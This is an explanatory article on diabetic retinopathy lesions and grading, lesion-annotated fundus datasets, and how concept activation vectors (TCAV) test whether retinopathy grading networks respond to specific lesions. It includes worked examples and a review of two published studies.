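# Lesion-level concept explanations for diabetic retinopathy and retinal imaging

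## What are the lesions of diabetic retinopathy, and how do they set the grade?

Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes causes to the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. *Retinal lesion annotation on fundus imaging* (Lepetit-Aimon, Playout and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 103 million adults had the disease in 2020, or 22% of people with diabetes, and that it is the leading cause of blindness between the ages of 25 and 75. Symptoms develop gradually and may go unnoticed at first (Conquer, Lambolais and colleagues, 2025, *Comprehensive Review of Open-Source Fundus Image Databases for Diabetic Retinopathy Diagnosis*), so health services screen people with diabetes before they notice anything wrong. A technician takes a fundus photograph, a colour photograph of the back of the eye, and a trained human grader assigns a severity grade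 based on the lesions, the visible spots and patches of damage.

Neural networks can now assign the same grades from the same photographs, but a grade alone gives a doctor no reason to accept it. In *MAPLES-DR*, Lepetit-Aimon, Boucher and colleagues (2024) borrow the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology's principle that an explanation has to be meaningful to its audience. For ophthalmologists, that means explaining a grade in terms of lesions, as they already do when justifying one to each other.

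### What the lesions look like and what causes them

Two landmarks help in reading a fundus photograph. The optic disc is the bright round area where the optic nerve leaves the eye. The macula is a darker area near the centre that serves detailed vision, with the fovea at its middle. Human graders divide the retina into four quadrants, using a horizontal line through the disc and fovea and a vertical line through the fovea.

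Microaneurysms are the earliest visible sign. They form where the wall of a capillary weakens and bulges, and they appear as red dots with sharp edges, usually less than 125 micrometres across (Asiri, Hussain and colleagues, 2018, *Deep Learning based Computer-Aided Diagnosis Systems for Diabetic Retinopathy*). When a microaneurysm bursts, it leaves a dot hemorrhage, which is also small, round and red. Only fluorescein angiography, a series of photographs taken after a dye injection, can distinguish the two with certainty. Blot hemorrhages are larger and have vaguer edges. Dot and blot hemorrhages lie in the deeper layers of the retina, while hemorrhages near its surface are flame-shaped.

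Leaking capillaries also let out fats and proteins, which settle as hard exudates, yellowish deposits with sharp margins, often in clumps or rings. Soft exudates, which many doctors call cotton wool spots, are pale patches with blurred borders. They form instead where the blood supply fails and material stops moving along the nerve fibres and piles up. High blood pressure and blocked veins can also cause them, so a soft exudate is not proof of diabetic damage. Drusen, the deposits typical of age-related macular degeneration, are bright too, and the MAPLES-DR annotators marked a fair number of bright lesions as "uncertain" because they could not tell which of the three they were.

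The remaining lesions are changes in the vessels themselves. In venous beading, a vein narrows and widens along its length like a string of beads. Intraretinal microvascular abnormalities (IRMA) are irregular vessels within the retina, either widened capillaries or newly grown ones. Neovascularization is the growth of new vessels out of the retina or optic disc towards the vitreous, the gel that fills the eye. These fragile vessels can bleed in front of the retina or into the vitreous, and the fibrous tissue that grows with them can pull the retina loose. IRMA and neovascularization are hard to distinguish in a colour photograph, which makes grading harder because IRMA is a sign of grade 3 while neovascularization defines grade 4.

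### The international scale

Clinical trials had long used the detailed staging system of the Early Treatment Diabetic Retinopathy Study, a large American trial. This system had too many levels for ordinary practice, and the American Academy of Ophthalmology's *International Clinical Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema Disease Severity Scales* (2002) reports that the vast majority of physicians did not use it. A workshop in April 2002 therefore agreed on a simpler scale, the work of 31 people from 16 countries. Wilkinson, Ferris and colleagues (2003) published it in *Proposed international clinical diabetic retinopathy and diabetic macular edema disease severity scales*. Most public datasets of retinal photographs with five grades follow this scale. The criteria below come from *A deep learning system for detecting diabetic retinopathy across the disease spectrum*, which lists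 them for its own labels.

| Grade | Name | Criteria |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No apparent retinopathy | No abnormalities |
| 1 | Mild non-proliferative | Microaneurysms only |
| 2 | Moderate non-proliferative | More than just microaneurysms, but less than grade 3 |
| 3 | Severe non-proliferative | Any of: more than 20 intraretinal hemorrhages in each of 4 quadrants; definite venous beading in 2 or more quadrants; prominent IRMA in 1 or more quadrants. No sign of grade 4 |
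| 4 | Proliferative | Neovascularization, vitreous or preretinal hemorrhage, or both |

Doctors call the criteria for grade 3 the 4-2-1 rule, after the number of quadrants each one requires. *Early Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy and Severity Scale Measurement* (Khatun and Hossain, 2019) reports that 52–75% of patients who meet the rule progress to proliferative disease within a year.

The three criteria do not carry equal weight as predictors. The Academy's summary singles out IRMA and venous beading as most predictive of progression. *The Role of Different Retinal Imaging Modalities in Predicting Progression*, a survey, adds that hemorrhages are easier to recognise but predict progression less well, and that exudates, hard or soft, do not indicate the presence of either vessel change. Exudates appear nowhere in the criteria for grade 3. An explanation that credits them with moving an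 eye from grade 2 to grade 3 has therefore named something that often accompanies severe disease but that the scale does not use at that border. (Hard exudates near the fovea do matter for macular edema, a swelling of the central retina, which has a separate scale.)

Other schemes set different boundaries between grades. An eye with a few microaneurysms and one dot hemorrhage is grade 2 on the international scale, if the scale is read literally, but R1, the lowest disease grade, under the Scottish protocol. Cleland (2023) compares the two schemes in *Comparing the International Clinical Diabetic Retinopathy (ICDR) severity scale*. Users of the international scale also apply it differently. *Comparison of Validity and Reliability of Manual Consensus Grading vs. Automated AI*, a screening study in Oslo, allowed dot hemorrhages in grade 1.

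Such choices change the grades of many eyes. The French MESSIDOR photographs came with their own four-level scale. When Canadian retina specialists regraded 198 of them for MAPLES-DR, they moved half of the eyes originally graded as healthy to mild, along with many from the top two levels. The specialists had better tools for spotting small red dots, and their guideline required at least four hemorrhages for grade 2, while MESSIDOR required one.

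### Two eyes with the same lesions

Suppose two eyes both have microaneurysms, hemorrhages and hard exudates. Neither has soft exudates, venous beading, IRMA, neovascularization or bleeding in front of the retina. They differ only in where the hemorrhages lie.

| Hemorrhages | Upper temporal | Upper nasal | Lower temporal | Lower nasal | Total | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye A | 24 | 22 | 26 | 21 | 93 | 3 |
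| Eye B | 30 | 28 | 25 | 12 | 95 | 2 |

Eye A has more than 20 hemorrhages in every quadrant, so it meets the first criterion for grade 3. Eye B has more hemorrhages in total but 20 or fewer in one quadrant, so it is grade 2. A list of which lesion types are present is the same for both eyes, so any rule that grades from this list alone must get at least one of them wrong.

Except at the border between grades 2 and 3, the grade depends only on which lesions are present. An eye without lesions is grade 0, an eye with only microaneurysms is grade 1, and any eye with neovascularization is grade 4. Separating grade 2 from grade 3 is harder because the criteria involve lesion counts, the number of quadrants affected, and terms like "prominent". They also include venous beading, which is not among the six lesions outlined in FGADR, the main dataset for this work: microaneurysms, hemorrhages, hard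 exudates, soft exudates, IRMA and neovascularization.

Human graders do not seem to count lesions. In a 2026 study, Lepetit-Aimon and colleagues had three senior retina specialists outline every lesion of four types in 51 photographs, then computed grades from the outlines with a simplified version of the Canadian rules. One specialist had marked so many hemorrhages that 31 of the 45 mild and moderate eyes came out as grade 2 or 3, mostly too high. When the same three specialists graded the photographs by eye, that bias disappeared. Their agreement was 0.92 by eye and 0.74 by rule, on a coefficient where 1 is perfect. Nearly three quarters of the photographs showed mild disease, so the comparison provides little evidence about severe cases. It suggests that the grades used to train a network reflect an overall judgement as much as the written criteria, and that a network could reproduce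 them well without learning the 4-2-1 rule.

### How a grading model learns

A grading model is a neural network that takes a photograph, represented as three colour values per pixel, and returns a grade. The network has a series of layers, each of which computes weighted sums of its inputs, applies a simple operation such as replacing negative results with zero, and passes the results to the next layer. The last layer produces five scores, which a standard formula converts into five probabilities, one per grade.

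Training adjusts the weights, which start out unsuited to the task. For each training photograph, the computer calculates a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the grade that a human assigned. The penalty is about 1.6 if that probability was 0.2, and about 0.2 if it was 0.8. The computer then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats this process over the whole collection many times.

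Storås and Sundgaard (2024), in *Looking into Concept Explanation Methods for Diabetic Retinopathy Classification*, trained their grading models starting from existing networks trained on everyday photographs. They combined four collections totaling 42,374 retinal photographs and used about 80% for training. Roughly two thirds of the photographs were grade 0 and about 3% were grade 4, so they sampled the rare grades more often to keep grade 0 from dominating.

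The penalty depends only on the grade and not on any lesion, so any pattern that helps predict the grade will lower the penalty, whether or not an ophthalmologist would recognise the pattern. What the network learns is spread across its weights and activations. An activation here means the whole list of numbers that one layer computes for one photograph. In a modern network this list may contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, and no single number has to correspond to anything with a name.

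A concept is a property that people define and use to explain the model. In this field it is usually the presence of one type of lesion, such as hard exudates. Researchers give the model photographs with and without the lesion and look for the difference in the model's activations.

### What makes an explanation faithful

An explanation is faithful if it names what the model used. An unfaithful explanation can still sound right to a doctor, because the lesions that a textbook links to a grade are usually in the photograph. For example, "The model graded this eye 3 because of its hemorrhages" may be medically sound even if the model did not use the hemorrhages.

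Such sentences tend to be used for three different claims. The first is that a simple classifier, given only the model's activations, can tell photographs with the lesion from photographs without it. The second is that a small change to the activations in the lesion's direction raises or lowers the score for a grade. The third, and strongest, is that the model would have given another grade if the lesion had been absent and everything else had stayed the same.

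A toy network shows how a score can respond to a direction labelled "exudates" even when exudates don't affect the score. Suppose a layer computes two numbers for each photograph, *a*, which rises with the hemorrhages, and *b*, which rises with the hard exudates, and suppose the score for grade 3 is 2*a*. Exudates can be read from *b*, but *b* has no effect on the score. A researcher then looks for the "exudate direction" by comparing photographs with and without exudates. Eyes with exudates usually have more hemorrhages too, so the direction may come out as 0.6 along *a* and 0.8 along *b*. A step of length 1 in that direction raises the score by 1.2, although erasing every exudate from the photograph would leave the score unchanged.

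An eye with prominent IRMA and more than 20 hemorrhages in every quadrant meets two criteria for grade 3, either of which is sufficient. A model that followed the scale exactly would keep the eye at grade 3 if one finding were removed, and would lower it to grade 2 only if both were. An unchanged grade after one type of lesion is removed is therefore weak evidence that the model ignores that type, unless the experimenter knows what else was in the eye.

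### Photographs with lesion labels

All of these claims need photographs in which someone has marked the lesions, and such photographs are scarce. Conquer and colleagues distinguish labels, which give a grade for a whole image, from annotations, which show where each lesion is. A grade takes one judgement per photograph. Outlining lesions took the MAPLES-DR specialists up to an hour for the worst eyes, even with computer-drawn outlines to start from. Storås and Sundgaard give these counts for four datasets in common use, as the number of photographs that contain each lesion:

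| | FGADR | DDR | DIARETDB1 | IDRiD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs with annotations | 1,842 | 757 | 89 | 81 |
| Microaneurysms | 1,424 | 570 | 80 | 81 |
| Hemorrhages | 1,456 | 601 | 54 | 80 |
| Hard exudates | 1,279 | 486 | 48 | 81 |
| Soft exudates | 627 | 239 | 36 | 40 |
| IRMA | 159 | not annotated | not annotated | not annotated |
| Neovascularization | 49 | not annotated | not annotated | not annotated |

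IRMA and neovascularization, the two lesions that most strongly indicate severe disease, have the fewest examples. All the examples in this table come from FGADR, which has 159 photographs with IRMA and 49 with neovascularization. A test set containing a tenth of FGADR would have about five photographs with neovascularization. FGADR is also the only one of the four datasets that combines grades with all six lesions. This matters most for concept bottleneck models, which need both kinds of label on the same photographs because they predict the lesions first and compute the grade from those predictions.

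Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2020) wanted severe cases for FGADR, the dataset they describe in *A Benchmark for Studying Diabetic Retinopathy*. So they trained a grading model on another collection and used it to select hospital photographs it placed at grades 2 to 4. Over more than ten months, two resident ophthalmologists drew the outlines and a senior physician checked them. FGADR has only 101 photographs at grade 0, far fewer than a screening clinic would produce.

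FGADR also has 287 images at grade 4. At most 49 of these can have annotated neovascularization, so at least 238 must have been graded 4 for another reason, perhaps bleeding in front of the retina or new vessels that nobody outlined. A model trained on FGADR's grades could learn to recognise most of its grade 4 images without relying on neovascularization, the lesion that is supposed to define the grade.

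The datasets also differ in annotation style. Lepetit-Aimon and colleagues note in the MAPLES-DR paper that FGADR mostly outlines clusters of lesions as single areas, while IDRiD and DDR outline each lesion separately. A cluster outline is enough to establish that lesions are present, but it can't be used to count the hemorrhages in a quadrant.

MAPLES-DR is small but covers more of the eye. Seven retina specialists outlined ten structures in 198 MESSIDOR photographs, including the vessels, the optic disc and the macula, which are needed to describe where a lesion is. They did not separate IRMA from neovascularization because they had no angiography. Lepetit-Aimon and colleagues also advise against using their maps of new vessels or soft exudates to evaluate models that detect those lesions, because there are so few examples.

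*A Deep Learning Model for Classification of Diabetic Retinopathy* (delaPava, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2021) provides labels for venous beading, which is absent from all of the above. One retina specialist recorded whether each of six findings was present in 3,209 photographs from the American EyePACS screening programme and 1,689 from Messidor-2. Venous beading appears in 720 of the EyePACS photographs and 47 of those from Messidor-2. The collection has no outlines, and IRMA is not among the six findings.

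### How well annotators agree on microaneurysms

Annotations depend on individual judgment, and specialists often disagree about microaneurysms. In the 2026 study, all three specialists marked only 10% of the microaneurysms that at least one of them marked, compared with 35% of hemorrhages and 57% of hard exudates. The F1 score combines the share of an annotator's marks that a colleague confirmed with the share of the colleagues' marks that the annotator also made. It was 0.37 for microaneurysms and 0.71 for hard exudates, where 1 is full agreement.

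Much of this disagreement is about how to label lesions. Half of the microaneurysms each annotator marked were classed as hemorrhages by at least one colleague. Two of the specialists later reviewed their disputed cases together and still could not agree on a classification. Some of the "microaneurysms" turned out to be dust on the camera lens, which appeared at the same coordinates in multiple patients' images. When Lepetit-Aimon and colleagues merged microaneurysms and hemorrhages into a single class of red lesions, the F1 score rose to 0.63, and they recommend this merger wherever a colour photograph is the only evidence. However, the merger makes grades harder to explain, because the difference between a microaneurysm and a dot hemorrhage is, on a literal reading of the grading criteria, the difference between grade 1 and grade 2.

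The study did not tell its annotators how finely to mark, and clearer instructions might have improved agreement. Agreement should also be higher than these figures when annotators only label whether a whole photograph shows microaneurysms, since two people can agree that an eye has them while pointing at different dots. But in an eye with only one or two dots, the label depends on whether those dots are microaneurysms, which is what specialists disagree about. Agreement also depends on the type of image. *Retinal Microaneurysms Detection using Local Convergence Index Features* (2017) reports that two experts agreed better on which eyes had any microaneurysms when they used laser scans than when they used colour photographs.

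Agreement appears much higher when annotators start from the same computer-drawn outlines. In a second round with 16 photographs, one of the specialists and two junior colleagues corrected the output of a segmentation network, and the F1 score for microaneurysms reached 0.99. They had left nearly all of the outlines unchanged, and no two people added the same lesion by hand. The score therefore reflects the outlines they were given more than agreement in their judgement. The same caution applies to MAPLES-DR, where about three quarters of the annotated area of microaneurysms, hemorrhages and hard exudates came directly from a network.

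### How large a microaneurysm is in pixels

Networks rarely receive a photograph at full resolution. Many standard ones take an image 224 pixels wide, while Storås and Sundgaard used 620. Dividing the real width of the photographed retina by the image's width in pixels gives the width of retina each pixel covers, which is the conversion in *A Generic Pixel Pitch Calibration Method for Fundus Camera*. Dividing a microaneurysm's diameter by that width gives the number of pixels it spans in the resized image.

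A common fundus camera covers 45 degrees, or roughly 13 millimetres of retina at the usual approximation of 0.29 millimetres per degree for an adult eye. If the retina fills the width of the image, one pixel spans 13,000 / 224 ≈ 58 micrometres in a 224 × 224 image and 13,000 / 620 ≈ 21 micrometres in a 620 × 620 image. A microaneurysm at the usual upper limit of 125 micrometres is then about 2 pixels wide in the smaller image, covering about 4 of its 50,176 pixels, and about 6 pixels wide in the larger, covering about 28 of its 384,400.

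Measured lesions give nearly the same answer without the assumption about millimetres. In the 2026 study, the microaneurysms marked by the segmentation network averaged 13 pixels across in 45-degree photographs 1,500 pixels wide. That scales to 1.9 pixels in an image 224 pixels wide and 5.4 in one 620 pixels wide. Shrinking an image also blends each dot with the retina around it, which lowers its contrast. At 224 pixels, the only lesion that separates grade 1 from grade 0 is a faint smudge covering about four pixels, so a model that still distinguishes the two grades may be relying on signs that are not on the lesion list.

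## How does a concept activation vector test a grading model for a lesion?

Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) measures whether a network's score for a grade responds to a lesion. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method and tried it on several models, including one that grades retinopathy. TCAV works on a trained network without retraining it, and the training photographs need no lesion labels. A researcher needs a few dozen photographs with the lesion, a similar number without it, and access to the network's activations and gradients.

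### From photographs to a direction

The researcher first chooses photographs with and without the lesion. Kim and colleagues found that 30 pictures per concept could be enough for everyday images. Storås and Sundgaard used 45 retinal photographs with each lesion and 45 without it.

Kim and colleagues usually compare a concept with random pictures. This works for stripes, because few random pictures are striped, but less well for common lesions. Hemorrhages appear in 79% of FGADR's photographs, so most photographs in a random comparison set would show them too. Storås and Sundgaard instead chose comparison photographs without the lesion and balanced the other findings between the two sets. Without this balance, the direction could mix lesions that often occur together, as it did in the toy network.

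Next, the researcher runs both sets through the network and records the activations of one layer. In many layers the activations form a grid with several numbers at each position, which Kim and colleagues join into one long list. The choice of layer affects the result. When Kim and colleagues tested everyday images, colours were easy to recognise from the activations of any layer, while objects and people were easier to recognise from later ones. Storås and Sundgaard used the last block before the output of DenseNet-121, a standard image network.

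The researcher then fits a linear classifier to the two sets of activations. The classifier multiplies each number in the list by a weight, adds up the results, and predicts that the lesion is present if the total exceeds a threshold. The points where the total equals the threshold form the boundary between the two groups, which is a line if the layer has two numbers and a flat surface if it has three. The weights form a vector, called the concept activation vector (CAV), that is perpendicular to this boundary and points towards the side with the lesion.

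There are several ways to fit the classifier. The simplest one compared in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) is to subtract the average activation of the comparison photographs from the average activation of the photographs with the lesion. Suppose a layer outputs two numbers, which average (5, 4) for photographs with microaneurysms and (1, 1) for photographs without them. The difference is (4, 3), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives a CAV of (0.8, 0.6) with length 1.

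A classifier can separate the two sets without having found the lesion. The last block of DenseNet-121 has 1,024 channels, so it gives at least 1,024 numbers per photograph. With only 90 photographs, a linear classifier can almost always separate even two randomly assigned groups in that many dimensions. Kim and colleagues therefore measured the classifier's accuracy on images they had held back. High accuracy on new photographs shows that the activations carry information associated with the lesion. In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) leave for the next step the question of whether the network uses that information.

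### From the direction to a score

That step takes one photograph at a time and computes how fast the score for a grade changes as the activations move along the CAV. For a photograph *x*, this directional derivative is

S(x) = lim (ε → 0) [h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x))] / ε = ∇h(f(x)) · v

- *f*(*x*) is the list of activations that the chosen layer computes for *x*.
- *v* is the CAV, with length 1.
- *h* is the rest of the network, from that layer to the score for one grade, before the conversion to probabilities.
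- ε is the length of a step along the CAV, and "lim" is the value that the fraction approaches as ε shrinks to zero.
- ∇*h* is the gradient, a list of how fast the grade's score changes as each activation rises.
- The dot means multiplying the matching entries of two lists and adding up the results.

The TCAV score is the share of photographs for which this derivative is positive:

TCAV = |{x ∈ X : S(x) > 0}| / |X|

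Here *X* is the set of photographs with a given grade, the braces select those with a positive derivative, and the vertical bars count the members of a set. The grade comes from the dataset, so *X* can include photographs that the model graded differently. Each score is for one lesion, one grade and one layer.

In an example with four grade 1 photographs, the CAV for microaneurysms is (0.8, 0.6). The gradient for the first photograph is (1, 0.5), so the derivative along the CAV is 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1.

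| Photograph | Gradient of the grade 1 score | Directional derivative | Positive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0.5) | 1.1 | Yes |
| 2 | (0.5, −1) | −0.2 | No |
| 3 | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.22 | Yes |
| 4 | (−1, 2) | 0.4 | Yes |

Three of the four derivatives are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75.

The size of the derivatives does not affect the TCAV score. The derivative for photograph 1 is five times as large as the one for photograph 3, but each counts once. If the derivative for photograph 2 were −20 instead of −0.2, the average would be strongly negative, but the score would still be 0.75. *On Interpretability of Deep Learning based Skin Lesion Classifiers* (2020) notes the same property, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a measure could take size into account. A lesion with a TCAV score of 0.9 raises the grade's score in more photographs than one with 0.7, but perhaps by very little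 in each, so it is not necessarily more important to the model.

A TCAV score near 1 means that moving towards the lesion usually raises the grade's score, and a TCAV score near 0 usually means that moving towards the lesion lowers the grade's score. But Schnoor and colleagues point out that a derivative of exactly zero also counts as "not positive". A lesion whose direction had no effect on the grade's score for any photograph would therefore have a TCAV score of 0, the same as a lesion that always counted against the grade.

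The derivative also measures the change in only one grade's score, while the model's decision depends on the scores for all five. A step towards hemorrhages could raise the score for grade 2 but raise the score for grade 3 more. The probability of grade 2 could then fall even though the derivative of its score was positive.

### Testing whether a score could be due to chance

Any two sets of photographs produce a CAV and a score, so a single high score proves little. Among the four photographs above, the gradients of photographs 1 and 3 point the same way, and those of photographs 2 and 4 point in opposite directions. Any direction therefore scores either 0.75 or 0.25, unless a derivative is exactly zero. Half of all random directions would score as high as the microaneurysm direction.

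Over many random directions, the average score is 0.5. Reversing a direction changes the sign of every derivative, so a score of 0.75 becomes 0.25, and a random direction is as likely as its reverse. Kim and colleagues therefore use 0.5 as the null value, the result to expect if the concept has no consistent effect. They repeat the procedure with new random comparison sets, typically 500 times, and fit a new CAV each time. A two-sided t-test then compares the scores with 0.5:

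t = (m − 0.5) / (s / √n)

where *m* is the mean score, *s* is the standard deviation of the scores and *n* is the number of runs. The further *t* is from zero, the harder it is to explain the result by chance.

Each additional test increases the chance of a false positive, so Kim and colleagues apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of hypotheses. They set this number to 2, which would lower the usual threshold of 0.05 to 0.025. Storås and Sundgaard used 20 comparison sets for each lesion and a paired t-test with a threshold of 0.05. They tested six lesions at four grades, for a total of 24 combinations. If none of these had a real effect, about one would still pass at that threshold (24 × 0.05 = 1.2).

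A statistically significant effect can also be very small. Suppose the scores have a mean of 0.52 and a standard deviation of 0.1. With 20 runs, *t* is about 0.9, well within chance. With 500 runs, *t* is about 4.5, highly significant, even though the lesion's direction raises the grade's score in barely more than half of the photographs.

The test also accounts only for variation in the comparison photographs, because the photographs with the lesion stay the same in every run. A lesion can pass even if another 45 examples of it would have given a different direction. FGADR has only four examples of neovascularization beyond the 45 that Storås and Sundgaard used, too few for a second set to check this.

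Researchers disagree about how to get a stable score. Wenkmann and Garreau showed that a CAV's variance falls roughly in proportion to 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of random comparison images, but the variance of the TCAV score often stopped falling. They attribute this to images with derivatives close to zero, where a tiny change in the CAV flips the derivative's sign. They recommend splitting the comparison images into several moderately sized sets and averaging the scores, since the variance of the average falls as the number of runs increases.

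Schnoor and colleagues recommend fitting a single CAV to all the images and replacing the yes-or-no count with a gradual one. Each photograph contributes Φ(αS(x)), where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value and α sets how sharply the count changes around zero. A derivative near zero contributes about one half. With α = 1, the four photographs contribute 0.86, 0.42, 0.59 and 0.66, for a score of 0.63 instead of 0.75. They calculate that, with a suitable α, this method gives the same average result as the repeated runs, with about a third less variance. The calculation assumes that errors in the derivative follow a bell curve, and their experiments used photographs of birds, so the gain for retinal lesions is uncertain. The choice of count matters most for lesions with weak effects, because these have the most derivatives near zero.

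### Comparing one lesion with another

Related concepts often have CAVs that point in similar directions. To tell them apart, a researcher can train the classifier to separate photographs of one lesion from photographs of another, instead of from a general comparison set. Kim and colleagues call the result a relative CAV. With three or more concepts, they compare each one with the pooled examples of the others. They used relative CAVs for their retinopathy concepts.

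Relative CAVs change what the score means. If each CAV is a difference between averages, before any scaling to length 1, the relative CAV for hemorrhages against microaneurysms is the hemorrhage CAV minus the microaneurysm CAV, and the derivatives subtract in the same way. If the derivative is 1.0 for hemorrhages and 0.6 for microaneurysms, the relative derivative is 0.4, so the photograph counts as positive. The relative derivative is also 0.4 if the two derivatives are −0.6 and −1.0, when both lesions lower the grade's score. A high relative score therefore shows that the derivative is usually larger for hemorrhages than for microaneurysms, but not whether either lesion raises the grade's score.

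Photographs for such a comparison are also hard to find. FGADR's lesion counts imply that at least 1,038 of its photographs show both microaneurysms and hemorrhages, and at most 386 show microaneurysms without hemorrhages.

### Why a TCAV score is not a lesion detector

A TCAV score is a single number for a whole grade, so it doesn't show whether a particular photograph contains a lesion. People identify the lesions in the example photographs before the procedure starts. A lesion can have a high score for a grade even if the photographs of that grade don't show it. For example, on a literal reading of the international scale, grade 1 eyes have no hemorrhages, but hemorrhages can have a high TCAV score for grade 1 if a step in the hemorrhage direction would raise the model's grade 1 score.

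*Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* correctly describes the retinopathy experiment as a test of how important different diagnostic concepts were to the model. Several reviews instead describe TCAV as a detector. Singh, Sengupta and Lakshminarayanan (2020), in *Explainable Deep Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis*, write that TCAV "successfully detected the presence of microaneurysms" in the experiment. Ennab and Mcheick (2022) make the same claim in *Designing an Interpretability-Based Model to Explain the Artificial Intelligence Algorithms in Healthcare*, and *Enhancing interpretability and accuracy of AI models in healthcare* recommends TCAV for detecting microaneurysms.

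The linear classifier behind the CAV could serve as a detector, since it sorts photographs into those with and without the lesion. Anyone using it that way would need to report its accuracy on new photographs. The TCAV score does not measure this accuracy, because it uses only the direction of the classifier's weights and the gradients of the grading model.

The TCAV score also can't explain an individual patient's grade. The 0.75 in the example includes photograph 2, where a step towards microaneurysms lowers the grade 1 score. A doctor could look at the derivative for a single photograph instead, but its sign may depend on which comparison photographs the researcher happened to draw. If another set tilted the CAV by about 21 degrees, from (0.8, 0.6) to (0.96, 0.28), the derivative for photograph 2 would change from −0.2 to 0.2 and the derivative for photograph 4 from 0.4 to −0.4. The TCAV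 score would still be 0.75, but the explanations for two of the four patients would be reversed. Wenkmann and Garreau mention two adaptations for single images, CAVLI and Visual-TCAV. Visual-TCAV adds a heatmap of where the concept appears.

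## What have concept activation vectors shown about retinopathy grading models?

Few researchers have applied CAVs to retinopathy grading, and only two studies appear to have compared lesions grade by grade. Kim and colleagues used a grading model from Google in 2018, and Storås and Sundgaard used public photographs and their own model in 2024. In both studies, the lesions that define a grade mostly scored high for that grade. Each study also found a lesion that scored high for a milder grade than the grading scale links it to.

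### Google's grading model

Kim and colleagues report TCAV scores for grades 1 and 4 of the five-grade model that Krause and colleagues at Google described in 2017. Three signs scored high at grade 4: new vessels or the fibrous tissue that grows with them, bleeding in front of the retina or into the vitreous, and scars from laser treatment, which are not lesions. A fourth sign, labelled VB, scored low. Gomes, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Explainable AI*, expand VB as venous beading and call it non-diagnostic.

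That description applies only to grade 4, because definite venous beading in two or more quadrants is a criterion for grade 3. Venous beading also predicts progression to proliferative disease, so many grade 4 eyes probably still have it. It is therefore a more demanding control than an unrelated sign, because a model that responded to anything common in badly damaged eyes should have responded to venous beading too.

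The low score does not show that the model ignored venous beading, because Kim and colleagues used relative CAVs, which compare each concept with the pooled examples of the others. Suppose that, against a general comparison set, the derivatives of one photograph's grade 4 score are 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6 for the three diagnostic signs and 0.4 for venous beading, so all four signs raise the score. The first three average 0.8, so the relative derivative for venous beading is 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, and the photograph counts as negative for that sign. If each CAV is a difference between averages and all the sets are the same size, the four relative derivatives always add up to zero (here 0.4, 0.13, −0.13 and −0.4). At least one must therefore be negative in every photograph, unless all four are zero. CAVs from other linear classifiers need not follow this rule exactly, but a low score for one of the four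 signs is still weak evidence that the model ignores it.

At grade 1, microaneurysms scored high, as expected from the grading scale, but so did a concept labelled HMA. Kim and colleagues define HMA only as "aneurysms", but it most likely stands for "hemorrhages and microaneurysms", which the detailed staging system of the Early Treatment Diabetic Retinopathy Study grades together. This fits their data, in which HMA is more common at grade 2 than at grade 1.

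Kim and colleagues connected the HMA score to a known error in which the model often graded mild disease as moderate. The doctor they consulted said she would like to reduce the weight the model gives HMA at grade 1.

HMA's TCAV score for grade 1 can't explain this error by itself. A step towards HMA raises the model's score for grade 1, so it would cause overgrading only if it raised the grade 2 score by more. For example, if an eye scored 2.0 for grade 1 and 1.8 for grade 2, and the step added 0.3 and 0.6 respectively, the eye would move to grade 2, with 2.4 against 2.3. Kim and colleagues do not report HMA's TCAV score for grade 2, and even that score would not show which grade's score rose more, because TCAV scores leave out the size of the derivatives. The doctor's remedy could even make the error in this example worse, because without the extra 0.3 the grade 1 score would stay at 2.0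 and the gap would widen from 0.1 to 0.4.

### Six lesions at four grades

Storås and Sundgaard trained their model, a DenseNet-121, on four public collections: Kaggle's Diabetic Retinopathy Detection (35,126 photographs), APTOS (3,662), FGADR (1,842) and Messidor-2 (1,744). They removed the black background around each retina, enhanced the contrast, and kept each patient's photographs in a single split. They also trained an Inception V3, but it graded less well.

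DenseNet-121 correctly graded 81.2% of the test photographs. A model that always answered "grade 0" would reach about 68%. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for the five grades, was 62.3%, compared with 20% for always answering "grade 0". On the FGADR test photographs alone, accuracy was 66.7% and balanced accuracy 55.2%. Storås and Sundgaard acknowledge that earlier networks did at least as well, but consider the model good enough for a study of explanation methods.

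The TCAV scores group photographs by their grade in the dataset. A balanced accuracy of 62.3% implies that the model misgraded 42–47% of the diseased eyes, averaged over grades 1 to 4, if it recognised between 80% and 100% of the healthy eyes. The scores for a grade therefore include many photographs that the model placed in a different grade.

Storås and Sundgaard computed the TCAV scores on only 50 randomly chosen test photographs per grade because of limited computer memory. The choice of photographs alone gives a score of 0.8 a standard error of about 0.06 (√(0.8 × 0.2 / 50)). Their t-tests don't account for this error because they measure only variation between the 20 comparison sets. Lesions with similar scores might therefore rank differently in another sample of photographs.

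| Grade | Highest-scoring lesions | Criteria on the international scale |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Microaneurysms | Microaneurysms only |
| 2 | IRMA first; soft exudates and microaneurysms also in the top three | More than just microaneurysms, but less than grade 3 |
| 3 | Microaneurysms, hemorrhages, hard exudates, soft exudates and IRMA all high | More than 20 hemorrhages in each quadrant, venous beading, or prominent IRMA |
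| 4 | Neovascularization, then hard exudates and hemorrhages | Neovascularization, or vitreous or preretinal hemorrhage |

In slides for a 2023 workshop, Storås and Sundgaard describe the ranking as "highly in line with diagnostic criteria". The match is clearest at grades 1 and 4. For each of these grades, the grading scale singles out one of the six lesions, and that lesion ranked first. If every lesion were equally likely to rank first, the chance of both matches would be 1/6 × 1/6, or about 3%.

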